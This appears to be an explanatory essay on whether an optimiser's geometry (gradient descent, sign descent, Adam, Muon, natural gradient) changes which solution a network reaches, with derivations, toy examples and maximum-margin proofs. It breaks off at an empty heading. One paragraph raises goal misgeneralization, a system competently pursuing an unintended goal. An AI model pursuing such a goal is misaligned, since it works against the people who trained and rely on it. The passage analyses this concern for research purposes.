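# Does the choice of optimiser change what a trained AI system does, or only how fast it learns?

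## What an optimiser's geometry is, and what it means to hold the loss fixed

An optimiser is the rule a training program uses to change the weights of a neural network. The weights are the adjustable numbers, billions of them in a large language model, from which the network computes an output for each input. Training starts from random weights. The loss measures how badly the network does on its training examples. For a language model, it is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. The value of −log p is zero when the model is certain and correct, and large when it is confident and wrong. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. The optimiser uses the gradient to compute an update, a small change to all the weights at once, and training repeats this many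 thousands of times.

Gradient descent, the simplest rule, multiplies the slope of the loss for each weight by a small constant, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from that weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same but computes the slopes on a small random batch of examples, because using all the data for every step would take too much computation. Researchers have devised dozens of other rules, mostly to reduce the loss faster. Whether these rules also change what the finished network does is a harder question, since two networks can score equally well on the whole training set and still disagree on other inputs.

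### Steepest descent under different norms

It may seem that the gradient already fixes the direction of the update: go straight downhill. But the steepest direction is the one with the largest drop per unit of distance, and nothing in a list of weights fixes how to measure distance. Let g be the gradient and d the update. Close to the current weights, the loss changes by about g·d, the sum over all weights of slope times change. A larger d in a downhill direction always makes this linear estimate lower, so the step needs a charge for its size. Steepest descent takes the d that minimises

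$$g\cdot d+\frac{\|d\|^2}{2\eta}$$

where η is a positive constant that sets how far to go and ‖d‖ is a norm, a rule that assigns a size to each possible step.

To solve this, write d = −s·t, where t has size one and s ≥ 0 is the length of the step. The expression becomes −s(g·t) + s²/(2η). For any s, the best t is the one that makes g·t as large as possible. Call that largest value ‖g‖\* (the "dual norm" of the gradient). The expression is then a quadratic in s, lowest at s = η‖g‖\*, so the steepest step is d = −η‖g‖\*·t. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, give the same result with a "sharpness" λ in place of 1/η. The phrase "optimiser geometry" refers to the norm's effect on the direction of the step, since η affects only its length.

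| Measure of the step's size | Steepest step | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | $-\eta\, g$ | gradient descent |
| Largest change to any single weight | $-\eta\,\|g\|_1\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ | sign descent, close to Adam |
| Spectral norm of the step, as a matrix | $-\eta\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\,UV^\top$ | spectral descent, close to Muon |
| Fisher length, $\sqrt{d^\top F d}$ | $-\eta\,F^{-1}g$ | natural gradient |

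In the second row, ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. If the size of a step is the largest change it makes to any weight, moving every weight by the same amount is no larger a step than moving one weight by that amount. The best step therefore moves all the weights equally, each against the sign of its slope.

The weights of one layer form a matrix, and so does their gradient G. A matrix stretches its input along certain perpendicular directions. The stretch factors are its singular values, and the largest is its spectral norm. The decomposition G = UΣVᵀ separates the factors (Σ) from the directions (U and V). By the same reasoning as before, the best step under this norm stretches every available direction equally, which leaves UVᵀ. In the last row, F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a small weight change alters the model's output distribution, so the natural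 gradient measures a step by its effect on the outputs rather than by the size of the weight changes.

Gradient descent, sign descent and spectral descent can turn the same gradient into different updates. For example, the gradient matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values of 3, for the direction in which both coordinates move together, and 1, for the direction in which they move oppositely. Gradient descent keeps this 3:1 ratio. Sign descent replaces every entry with 1, which removes the weaker direction from the update. Spectral descent produces the identity matrix, which weights both directions equally.

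### The optimisers in use

Adam, for years the default optimiser in deep learning, keeps two running averages for each weight, m of the gradient and v of its square. It moves the weight by −η·m/√v, where η is the learning rate, apart from small corrections. Without the averaging, m/√v is the gradient divided by its own absolute value, which is its sign. AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step, separately from the rescaling. Muon averages the gradient matrix over recent steps and then sets all the non-zero singular values of the result to about one. The values are only approximately equal because Muon uses a few rounds of Newton–Schulz iteration, which takes less compute than an exact decomposition. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* that several developers now use Muon for production-scale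 language models.

Two older methods, AdaGrad and Shampoo, recur in the literature. AdaGrad divides each weight's slope by the square root of the sum of its squared past slopes. Shampoo extends this idea to matrices by multiplying the gradient on the left and right by inverse roots of accumulated gradient products. Without the accumulation, its step is UVᵀ, the spectral step. All of these methods multiply the gradient by something before taking the step. When the multiplier is a matrix P, such as F⁻¹ for the natural gradient, it is called a preconditioner.

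A norm describes an optimiser only approximately, and the details it leaves out can affect which solution training reaches. In *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, Li, Tang and Zou (2026) constructed a dataset on which a linear classifier trained by steepest descent with one example per batch, and no averaging of past gradients, reaches a fundamentally different solution from one trained by the same method on all the data at once. Averaging past gradients brings small-batch training back near the full-batch solution. An experiment that swaps AdamW for Muon usually changes the averaging, the learning rate and the effective weight decay as well as the norm.

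### When the optimiser has a choice

Suppose the loss is strictly convex and has a lowest point, like the bottom of a bowl. Then exactly one set of weights has the lowest loss. Every optimiser that converges to the minimum ends there, so its geometry can affect only how long it takes.

Suppose a model with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single example with input (1, 2) and target 1. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses the same toy dataset. Every pair of weights on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fits the example perfectly. The slopes of the loss in w₁ and w₂ are always in the ratio 1 to 2, so gradient descent with small steps, starting from (0, 0), moves along that direction and settles at (0.2, 0.4). From the same start, sign descent changes both weights equally and settles at (⅓, ⅓). Both solutions have zero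 loss, but on the new input (1, 0) one model outputs 0.2 and the other 0.33, and nothing in the training data determines which is better. An optimiser's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others when they fit the training data equally well.

The squared loss in this example is convex but not strictly convex. Whether the optimiser can affect more than speed depends on whether the minimum is unique, though writers on the subject often draw the line between convex problems and non-convex ones such as neural networks. Even a unique minimum guarantees the same result only if training reaches it, and training of large language models generally stops well short of any minimum. If the loss is shaped like a bowl, the weights that share a given loss above the minimum form a closed surface around the lowest point, and two optimisers approaching by different routes can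 cross that surface in different places.

### Four meanings of "the same loss"

Researchers who claim "same loss, different model" may have any of four comparisons in mind, and each has its own way of misleading.

Two runs can share a loss function, meaning they use the same formula on the same data. Nearly every comparison of optimisers meets this condition, but it controls for very little. Someone relying on it alone could conclude that two models trained for the same objective must have learned the same thing, which the line of perfect solutions above refutes. They could also make the opposite error and treat a half-trained model and a well-trained one as two different kinds of solution.

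A much better test is to compare models that have reached the same training loss, however long each took (matched loss). Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, compared SGD with Adam and other adaptive methods on one image task and three language tasks. The adaptive methods did worse on new data even where their training loss was equal or lower. Geometry may not explain all of the difference that remains at matched loss, because the models may have seen different amounts of data or be at different points of a learning-rate schedule. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that the loss curves of two optimisers can cross several times while the learning rate falls towards the end of training. A checkpoint from the middle of one run is therefore a poor comparison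 for the final model of another.

A third comparison matches validation loss, the loss on fresh examples from the same source as the training data. Models matched this way can still make different predictions. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, tested this on forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate, using four network types trained with SGD, Adam and Muon. When two optimisers were given the same starting weights and batches, the resulting models' predictions differed by 5 to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. In eleven of twelve comparisons, the gap in predictions was 1.3 to 7.8 times as large as the gap between repeated runs of one optimiser. The exception was Adam against Muon on the transformer, the network type behind today's language models, where switching optimiser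 changed the predictions no more than rerunning the same one did. The task is unusually noisy (simple linear formulas did as well as the networks), which gives models more room to differ than most problems would.

For language models, *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimisers, warns that similar validation loss can hide different performance on downstream tasks (the benchmarks and applications people use a model for), and recommends reporting both. Such differences don't always come from geometry. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in how much weight decay their pretraining used, and some pairs with similar pretraining loss still perform differently downstream. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) improved a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 15%, at nearly the same pretraining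 loss as the baseline. Their method takes a short run of trial steps, each on one data source, and passes the combined movement to an ordinary optimiser such as AdamW in place of the gradient. This steers training towards weights where the gradients from different data sources agree. The result is good evidence that equal loss leaves room for different abilities, but weak evidence about norms, because the researchers deliberately added the preference for such weights.

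The last comparison fixes the budget, so each model gets the same data or the same computation, whatever loss it reaches. This is how people usually train, but it makes it easy to mistake faster learning for different learning. Ruan and colleagues report that, at matched budgets, models trained with Muon cope better with corrupted images and text than models trained with Adam. If Muon had simply reached a lower loss on the same budget, that alone would produce some of the advantage. They also prove that Muon separates the classes by a wider margin at matched training loss, but only for a simplified one-layer classifier.

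Comparisons at matched budgets also depend on fair tuning. Wen and colleagues showed that tuning only the learning rate of a widely copied AdamW recipe could double its speed, enough to account for many published advantages over it. After careful tuning, they estimated that methods such as Muon were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) disputes this decline, reporting speed-ups of about 1.4 times for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters when the settings are scaled correctly with model size. Given this disagreement about speed, differences in behaviour at the same budget need careful interpretation.

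### Three levels of difference

Two networks can differ in their weights and features (the quantities a network computes internally on the way to an output) without behaving differently. For example, swapping two internal units together with all their connections changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same. Ruan and colleagues found that networks trained with Muon have features with higher effective rank, a measure of how many directions a set of features effectively uses. It would take a further experiment to connect this internal difference with anything a user would notice.

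Outputs on unfamiliar inputs are a more demanding level of comparison. The training data did not determine these outputs, so implicit bias can affect them most. The toy models above differ at this level, as do networks that cope differently with blurred photographs. The right baseline is the disagreement between two runs of the same optimiser with different random seeds, which Cortesi and colleagues used. Without it, ordinary run-to-run variation can be mistaken for an effect of geometry.

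Goal-like behaviour requires even more, namely a consistent pattern of acting to bring about some outcome across many situations. The worry in AI safety is goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal that matched the intended one during training. In principle, an optimiser could influence which of two goals a system learns when both fit the training data equally well, just as it picks a point on the line of perfect fits. But a few changed answers do not amount to a changed goal, and a higher effective rank is not evidence about goals either way.

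### The thesis and its rival

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the choice of optimiser affects the kind of solution a network reaches as well as how fast it gets there, and that researchers should design optimisers with this in mind. They distinguish the functions an architecture can represent from the smaller set that training can reach. In their view, the optimiser helps determine which functions are in the smaller set. One of their examples is a preconditioner that scales each weight's update by a power of the weight's own size. Small weights then barely move, so training leaves many of them near zero, and an engineer can prune the resulting sparse network with little harm. They accept slower convergence in return for this sparsity.

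They concede that rewriting the model in different variables could achieve the same effects, but argue that both routes deserve exploring, and that someone adapting a large pretrained model can no longer change its architecture but can still choose the optimiser. They answer the objection that a system should learn from data without built-in preferences by arguing that every training method already has some, so it is better to know what they are. Their demonstrations use small networks, several of them trained on handwritten digits, and they describe them as closer to thought experiments than to a method. They argue that optimisers can make a qualitative difference to what a model learns, but leave open how much of a difference the common ones make at scale.

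On the rival view optimisers mainly alter speed. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, give it a precise form. A standard formula predicts a language model's loss from its number of parameters N and the number of pieces of text D it trains on. They fitted one version to more than 250 training runs with five optimisers:

$$L=\frac{A}{(\rho_N N)^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{(\rho_D D)^{\beta}}+E$$

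All the optimisers share A, B, E and the exponents, and differ only in two multipliers, ρ_N and ρ_D, which both equal one for AdamW. A better optimiser thus acts like AdamW with a somewhat larger model or more data. The formula describes the loss, but not how two models with equal loss differ in what they do.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, defend a deeper, theoretical version of this view called the "volume hypothesis". On this hypothesis, the architecture makes simple functions occupy far more of the space of weights than complicated ones, and the optimiser only has to find low loss without favouring unusual regions of that space. Mingard (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, estimated how often SGD and its variants arrive at a given function, and how often randomly drawn weights that fit the training data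 would express it. The two probabilities agree well enough for Mingard to call the architecture's bias the main explanation of why networks generalise, with second-order differences that depend on tuning.

Yet Scherlis and Belrose accept that geometry plays some role. They suggest that Adam partly undoes the architecture's preference for simple functions, and that the natural gradient does so even more. This would explain why such methods often generalise worse than SGD. The dispute is therefore largely about the size of the effect.

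*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct empirical evidence for the rival view. The researchers examined more than 6,000 checkpoints of language models and found that models trained on the same data to similar loss had closely matching losses on downstream tasks, even across very different architectures. Optimisation settings made almost no difference, but the settings they varied were learning rates, schedules and amounts of weight decay. The only alternative optimiser was plain Adam, a close relative of AdamW. Its runs mostly failed to converge and the researchers left them out, so the comparison included no model trained under a different norm.

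## Proofs about which solution each optimiser reaches

In the two-weight example, where every solution lies on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, gradient descent from (0, 0) reaches (0.2, 0.4). Sign descent reaches (⅓, ⅓) if its steps shrink gradually towards zero. With fixed-size steps, it would keep jumping back and forth across the line. Multiplying each gradient by the preconditioner P = diag(4, 1) first makes every step in w₁ four times as large and leaves those in w₂ unchanged. The slopes are in the ratio 1 to 2, so the steps are in the ratio 4 to 2, and training ends at (0.5, 0.25). This model also has zero loss, but on the new input (1, 0) it outputs 0.5, compared with 0.2 for gradient descent and 0.33 for sign descent.

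Each of these solutions is the smallest on the line by some measure of size. Gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest Euclidean length. The preconditioned method finds the one with the smallest w₁²/4 + w₂², which gives w₁ less weight than w₂. Sign descent finds the one whose largest weight is smallest. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) prove the sign descent result for any linear model with one training example, however many outputs it has. They also prove that Muon, without momentum and with exact orthogonalisation, reaches the solution with the smallest spectral norm. Two optimisers with different norms can still produce the same model. With only one example, Muon finds the same solution as gradient descent, so it would also end at (0.2, 0.4).

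### A fixed preconditioner

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Put the training inputs in the rows of a matrix X and the targets in a vector y, and suppose there are more weights than examples. The gradient of the squared loss is Xᵀ(Xw − y), which is always a weighted sum of the training inputs. If P stays constant, every update therefore has the form PXᵀa for some vector a, and so does the sum of all the updates. Starting from zero, the final weights must be PXᵀa for some a, and they must also fit the data, so XPXᵀa = y. Solving for a gives

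$$w = PX^\top (XPX^\top)^{-1}y$$

provided that P is positive definite and no training input is a combination of the others. Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, use this formula and note that w is the solution with the smallest wᵀP⁻¹w.

The derivation doesn't use the step size, batch size or momentum, so as long as training converges, they change only its speed. The same is true of some preconditioners. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (2, 5) turns (1, 2) into (6, 12), which is six times as long but points in the same direction. Training with it takes larger steps along the same path and ends at (0.2, 0.4). A preconditioner changes the solution only if it moves the updates outside the span of the training inputs.

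The starting point also matters, because none of these methods would move from (1, 0), which already fits the example. More generally, a norm is quadratic if it has the form √(dᵀDd) for a fixed positive definite matrix D. Gunasekar and colleagues state that steepest descent with such a norm reaches the solution nearest to the start in that norm, whatever the step size.

### When the step size also chooses

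Gunasekar and colleagues show that steepest descent does not always reach the solution nearest to the starting weights, even when distance is measured in the norm it uses. They trained a model with three weights on two examples, using a norm built from the 4/3 powers of the weight changes. Different step sizes led to different solutions, and even infinitely small steps did not lead to the nearest one.

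This is because, under a quadratic norm, each step is a fixed matrix times the gradient, so the total movement is that matrix times the sum of the gradients. Under other norms, how a step transforms the gradient depends on the gradient's direction. The total movement then depends on the path taken, and the step size affects that path.

A preconditioner that changes during training has the same effect. One of the paper's examples uses the input (1, 2) and target 1 again, starts from (1, 1), and multiplies each slope by the current value of its weight. With very small steps, this method keeps w₂ equal to the square of w₁ and ends at (0.5, 0.25). With a learning rate of 0.1 and the loss (w₁ + 2w₂ − 1)², the slopes at the start are 4 and 8, so the first update lands on (0.6, 0.2), which is also a perfect fit, and training stops there. The two runs differ only in learning rate, so an experimenter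 who compares two optimisers at one learning rate each may be measuring an effect of the learning rates.

### Classification and the maximum margin

A linear classifier with weights w predicts an example's label y, which is +1 or −1, from the sign of w·x. The example's score is y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. The exponential loss L is the sum of e^(−score) over all the examples. The logistic loss is more common in practice and behaves almost identically when scores are large. The data are linearly separable if some weights classify every example correctly. Doubling those weights doubles every score and lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimise it, and training makes the weights grow forever. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number changes no prediction, so the classifier's predictions depend only on the direction in which the weights grow.

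The margin of a classifier is its smallest score on the training data divided by the norm ‖w‖ of its weights. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that steepest descent under any norm drives the margin measured in that norm to its largest possible value. If only one direction has this margin, the direction of the weights converges to it from every starting point and for every sufficiently small step size.

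For very small steps the core of the proof takes a few lines. Let u be the best direction, with norm one and margin γ. Moving along u raises every score at a rate of at least γ, so it lowers the loss at a rate of at least γL. The steepest direction does at least as well as u, so −log L rises by at least γ for each unit of distance travelled. After a distance S, then, −log L is at least γS minus a constant. The smallest score is at least −log L, because the loss includes that example's own term. Meanwhile ‖w‖ can't exceed S plus the norm of the starting weights. Dividing one by the other gives

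$$\text{margin}\;\ge\;\frac{\gamma S-\text{constant}}{S+\|w_0\|}$$

which approaches γ as S grows. The optimiser's norm enters because the proof measures all the distances in it.

When the only training example is (1, 2), labelled positive, gradient descent converges to the direction (1, 2) and sign descent to (1, 1). Both classify the example correctly, and the loss tends to zero in both cases. On the input (3, −2), the first gives 3 − 4 = −1 and the second gives 3 − 2 = 1, so they assign it to opposite classes.

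AdaGrad is an exception because its final direction can depend on the starting point and the step size. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that, for separable data, the slopes shrink so quickly that the sum of their squares, which AdaGrad accumulates, stays finite. The large slopes from the beginning of training therefore permanently affect the preconditioner.

### Which attacks a classifier resists

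A maximum margin can help a classifier resist adversarial attacks, which change an input slightly in order to change the model's answer. Adding δ to the input changes the score by w·δ. If the size of δ is limited, the most an attacker can change the score depends on how that size is measured. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) combined this observation with the maximum-margin theorem to show that, for linear classifiers on separable data, each steepest descent method finds the classifier that best resists one kind of attack on the training examples.

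Their corollary covers three methods. Sign descent gives the most resistance when an attack's size is measured as the sum of the changes to all the input's entries, and gradient descent does when it is measured as the Euclidean length. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest slope at each step, gives the most resistance when the size is the largest change to any one entry. One example, (1, 2), is enough to check this. The table gives the size an attack must reach before the example's score falls to zero.

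| Method | Direction of weights | Sum of changes | Euclidean length | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | **3** | 2.12 | 1.5 |
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 2.5 | **2.24** | 1.67 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | **2** |

The usual defence, adversarial training, generates attacks during training and teaches the model to withstand them, which takes considerable extra computation. Here the resistance needs no extra computation, but the choice of optimiser determines which kind the classifier gets. Changing every pixel of an image slightly keeps the largest change small, and sign descent, the close relative of Adam, does worst in the table against this type of attack. The guarantee covers only distances from the training examples, not the classifier's accuracy on new ones. Still, models with the same training loss behave differently, and the theory predicts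 the direction of the difference.

### From linear models to networks

Extending the theorem to neural networks requires the network to be homogeneous, which means that multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c. Networks made of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, are homogeneous if they have no offset terms and no skip connections (links that carry a signal past a layer unchanged). Transformers have skip connections, so they don't qualify.

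Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, studied steepest descent under any norm in homogeneous networks, using full batches, infinitely small steps and the exponential loss. They assume that the loss falls below one at some point, which means that the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on, they proved, a smoothed version of the margin in the optimiser's own norm never decreases. They also proved that any direction the weights settle into is a stationary point of this problem:

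$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{with every example's score at least }1$$

At a stationary point, no small change to the weights that respects the constraints can reduce the norm to first order. For a linear classifier the problem is convex, so a stationary point has the maximum margin. For a network, a stationary point may not have the maximum margin, and Tsilivis and colleagues cite cases under the Euclidean norm where it is not even the best among nearby solutions. The theorem establishes a bias towards a set of candidates that depends on the norm, but it leaves open whether two optimisers end at different networks, because one network could be a stationary point of both their problems.

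Because of momentum and Adam's rescaling, neither Adam nor Muon follows the steepest direction exactly, which complicates the analysis. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved that both come close enough to it late in training that their limits can be characterised. Adam's limit is a stationary point for the norm given by the largest weight, and Muon's is one for the norm given by the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix.

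Their assumptions are stronger. The network's output must vary smoothly with its weights, which excludes ordinary ReLUs but allows squared ReLUs. The learning rate must decay towards zero at a prescribed pace, Adam must omit the small constant that prevents division by zero, and Muon must orthogonalise exactly. They also assume that the direction of the weights converges, with a positive margin. Other researchers have proved this convergence for gradient descent, but it remains an open question for Adam and Muon.

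Developers who train with Muon generally use it for the weight matrices and Adam for everything else. Gronich and Vardi also cover this combination. Its norm is the larger of two quantities. The first is the largest spectral norm among the matrices, multiplied by the ratio of Adam's learning rate to Muon's. The second is the largest of the remaining weights. Changing one learning rate without the other therefore changes this norm as well as how fast each group of weights learns.

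The theory was tested on small two-layer networks, trained to classify handwritten digits as even or odd until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. At equal training loss, the networks trained with gradient descent had the largest Euclidean margin, and those trained with Muon had the largest spectral margin. Adam and its simpler relative Signum (sign descent with momentum) gave the largest margins in the norm they share. The same ordering held for networks with ordinary ReLU units, which the proof does not cover. The directions of the weights barely changed during the second half of training, which supports the assumption that these directions converge.

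### Mini-batches and momentum

All the margin results so far are for optimisers that use the whole training set for every update. Earlier work proved that SGD reaches the same Euclidean maximum margin as full-batch gradient descent, whatever the batch size. Baek, Song and Yun (2025) found in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* that the solution Adam reaches can depend on batch size.

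With full batches, successive gradients are nearly the same late in training, so Adam's ratio m/√v is close to the sign of the gradient. With one example per step, the denominator averages the squares of the separate examples' gradients, which can be large even when the gradients themselves cancel. Baek and colleagues constructed datasets in which all the entries of an input have the same absolute size, such as (2, 2, 2, −2) and (3, 3, −3, −3). With one example per step, the denominator is then the same for every weight, so Adam no longer rescales the weights relative to one another and converges to gradient descent's maximum margin. Full-batch Adam on the same data converges to sign descent's maximum margin. On other datasets, Adam with one example per step maximises a margin in a norm that depends on the data. Which margin Adam maximises therefore depends on both the batch size and the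 dataset.

Li and colleagues proved with a two-example dataset that sign descent on mini-batches can fail altogether. Take the input (1, −0.5) from class A and (0.5, −1) from class B, and give the model one row of weights for each class. Both inputs have the signs (+, −). A step on the first example adds (1, −1) to the weights of class A and subtracts it from those of class B, and a step on the second does the reverse. The weights therefore remain a multiple of a single pattern, however many steps follow. This pattern favours the same class for both inputs, so the model never classifies both correctly. If both examples are in one batch, their gradients partly cancel before the optimiser takes the sign. The update to class A then has the signs (+, +), which separates the two inputs immediately.

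Momentum repairs much of this by averaging the gradients before the optimiser distorts them. Li and colleagues showed that with momentum β, m batches in each pass through the data, and inputs whose absolute entries add up to at most R, steepest descent approaches a margin of at least

$$\rho=\gamma-2(1-\beta)\,m(m^2-1)\,R$$

provided that ρ is positive. The gap to γ closes as β approaches one, or as the batch grows to include all the data. For realistic settings, though, the bound is very weak. The maximum margin γ can't exceed 2R, so with a β of 0.95, the usual value for Muon, the bound guarantees nothing once there are three batches per pass. The method does far better than this in practice. In their experiment on 200 synthetic points, with ten batches per pass, a β of 0.99 was enough to reach the full-batch solution under the Euclidean norm, while 0.5 got only part of the way. They also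 proved that variance reduction, a technique that corrects each small batch using an occasional full gradient, restores the full-batch margin exactly for any batch size, though with slower guaranteed convergence.

With one example per batch and no momentum, spectral descent on a linear classifier is identical to gradient descent with steps of fixed length. Spectral descent equalises the gradient matrix's non-zero singular values, and a single example produces only one. On the dataset that Li and colleagues built for this case, the final direction depends on how many examples each class has, not on the sizes of the inputs, whereas the full-batch solution depends on the hardest examples, however rare they are.

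### How far the proofs reach

The maximum-margin theorems describe a limit that training approaches extremely slowly. Under gradient descent, the weights grow like the logarithm of the number of steps, so they are only about twice as large after a million steps as after a thousand. The share of the weights that comes from early training shrinks only as the rest grows. Training with a decaying learning rate can be just as slow. For a step size proportional to 1/t, where t is the step number, the margin gap in the bounds of Li and colleagues shrinks like 1/log t.

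If training continues forever, details that are negligible in practice can also determine which solution an optimiser reaches. Before orthogonalising the gradient, the standard version of Muon divides it by its norm plus a constant of 10⁻⁷, to avoid division by zero. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that because of this constant and the fixed number of Newton–Schulz iterations, Muon on a separable linear problem converges to the same maximum-margin solution as gradient descent instead of the spectral one. Once the gradient is much smaller than the constant, the division leaves a matrix with tiny singular values. The iterations multiply these by a nearly fixed number, so the update becomes proportional to the gradient.

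Their simplest case has one example, the matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal. Gradient descent's solution keeps the 2:1 ratio between the two diagonal weights, and the spectral solution makes them equal. With the constant, Muon's ratio drifts towards 2. Without it, five rounds of the usual iteration give a ratio between 5/9 and 3/4, which matches neither solution and gives the weaker direction more weight than the stronger one. Wu and colleagues recover the spectral solution by increasing the number of iterations during training, though for Muon's usual polynomial they also have to vary the constant.

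Muon can still differ from gradient descent in practice, because this result only takes effect when the gradient is extremely small. Muon's five iterations enlarge a very small singular value about 485 times, so they fail to bring it near one only once the gradient has shrunk to around 10⁻¹⁰. For these losses the gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to the loss, and no language model's pretraining loss comes anywhere near such a value. Adam has a similar constant and, according to earlier theory, also ends at gradient descent's margin when that constant is included. When Tsilivis and colleagues trained small networks on a pair of handwritten digits, Adam first behaved like sign descent and turned towards the Euclidean margin only after the loss fell below about 10⁻⁷. The idealised theorems, which leave these constants out, therefore probably describe real runs better than the limits that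 include them.

These proofs assume that the weights grow forever, which weight decay prevents. AdamW moves each weight by at most about the learning rate η per step, while the decay shrinks it by ηλ|w|, where λ is the strength of the decay, so no weight can stay much above 1/λ in size. Gronich and Vardi cite a 2024 proof by Shuo Xie and Zhiyuan Li that where AdamW converges, it reaches a stationary point of the loss subject to a cap on the size of the largest weight. The geometry of sign descent still applies, through this cap. But if the unconstrained loss has a single minimum inside the cap, the cap doesn't affect where training ends.

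The assumption that data are separable fits language modelling poorly. In ordinary text, the same opening can continue in different ways, so no model can assign a probability near one to every next word, and the loss cannot approach zero. For a linear classifier on data that no weights can separate, the loss usually has one finite minimum, which every optimiser that converges reaches. Large networks can still have many equally good solutions on non-separable data, but the maximum-margin theorems don't establish which one training will find. The theorems fit better when a large model trains for many passes on a small dataset that it can memorise.

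Even where the assumptions hold, a larger margin may not explain better predictions. Tsilivis and colleagues generated labels with a small network that had few non-zero weights, and trained larger networks to reproduce them. Coordinate descent favours sparse weights, so they expected it to generalise best, and more of its runs did reach high accuracy on new data. But the accurate runs did not consistently have the largest margins. The researchers also trained some networks with gradient descent until the networks classified every training example correctly, then switched to coordinate descent. The theorems apply from that point on, but the switch improved accuracy only slightly, far less than using coordinate descent from the start. In this experiment, most of the optimiser's effect on accuracy came before the proofs begin to apply.

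## Natural gradient: what it gains and loses by ignoring how a model is written down

The maximum-margin results depend on how an optimiser measures the size of a weight change. But a programmer can write the same model with many different sets of weights, and a step that is small in one set may be large in another. The natural gradient avoids depending on this choice by measuring how far a step moves the model's outputs.

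### Deriving the step from a limit on the outputs

Let p(y|x, θ) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives to output y for input x. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a step d in the weights moves these probabilities. It is the average of log p(y|x, θ) − log p(y|x, θ + d) over the inputs x and over outputs y sampled from the model before the step. It is zero if the step changes no probability, and positive otherwise.

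For a small step, expand the divergence in powers of d. The first-order term is zero: the probabilities of all outputs still have to add up to one, so their slopes cancel. This leaves a quadratic term:

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,d^\top F\,d,\qquad F=\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log p(y|x,\theta)\;\nabla\log p(y|x,\theta)^\top\big]$$

Here ∇ is the list of slopes with respect to the weights, and F is the Fisher information matrix. The outputs y in this average come from the model itself, so computing F doesn't use the training labels.

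Now allow only steps with ½dᵀFd ≤ ε, and choose the one that lowers the linearised loss g·d most. At the best step, the slopes of g·d and of the limit point in opposite directions, so g = −μFd for some positive μ, and therefore d = −F⁻¹g/μ. The limit ε affects only μ, which sets the length of the step. In practice a learning rate η usually takes the place of 1/μ. (In reinforcement learning, the same limit on an agent's choice of actions gives the natural policy gradient.)

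### Why the parameterisation drops out

Suppose a model has a single weight w that a programmer stores as φ, where w = φ². By the chain rule, if the loss has slope g in w, it has slope 2φg in φ. The Fisher matrix, here a single number, contains a squared derivative, so F in w becomes 4φ²F in φ.

Gradient descent changes φ by −2ηφg. This changes w by about 2φ times as much, which is −4ηwg. If the programmer had stored w directly, the change would have been −ηg. The natural gradient changes φ by −2ηφg/(4φ²F) = −ηg/(2φF), which changes w by about −ηg/F. The natural-gradient step for w stored directly is also −ηg/F. The same cancellation happens for any smooth, invertible change of variables, with any number of weights.

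For steps of ordinary size, the natural gradient gives only approximately the same result whether it updates w or φ, where w = φ². With w, g and F all equal to one and η = 0.1, updating w directly takes it to 0.9, while updating φ takes w to 0.95² = 0.9025. With η = 0.5, the results are 0.5 and 0.5625. In *Depth Without the Magic* (2021), Kerekes, Mészáros and Huszár state the conditions for exact invariance: infinitely small steps, a change of variables that is invertible at every point on the path (here φ = 0 would break it), and a Fisher matrix of full rank. In large models, the Fisher matrix usually lacks full rank if it is averaged over the training inputs alone.

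### What gradient descent gets from the parameterisation

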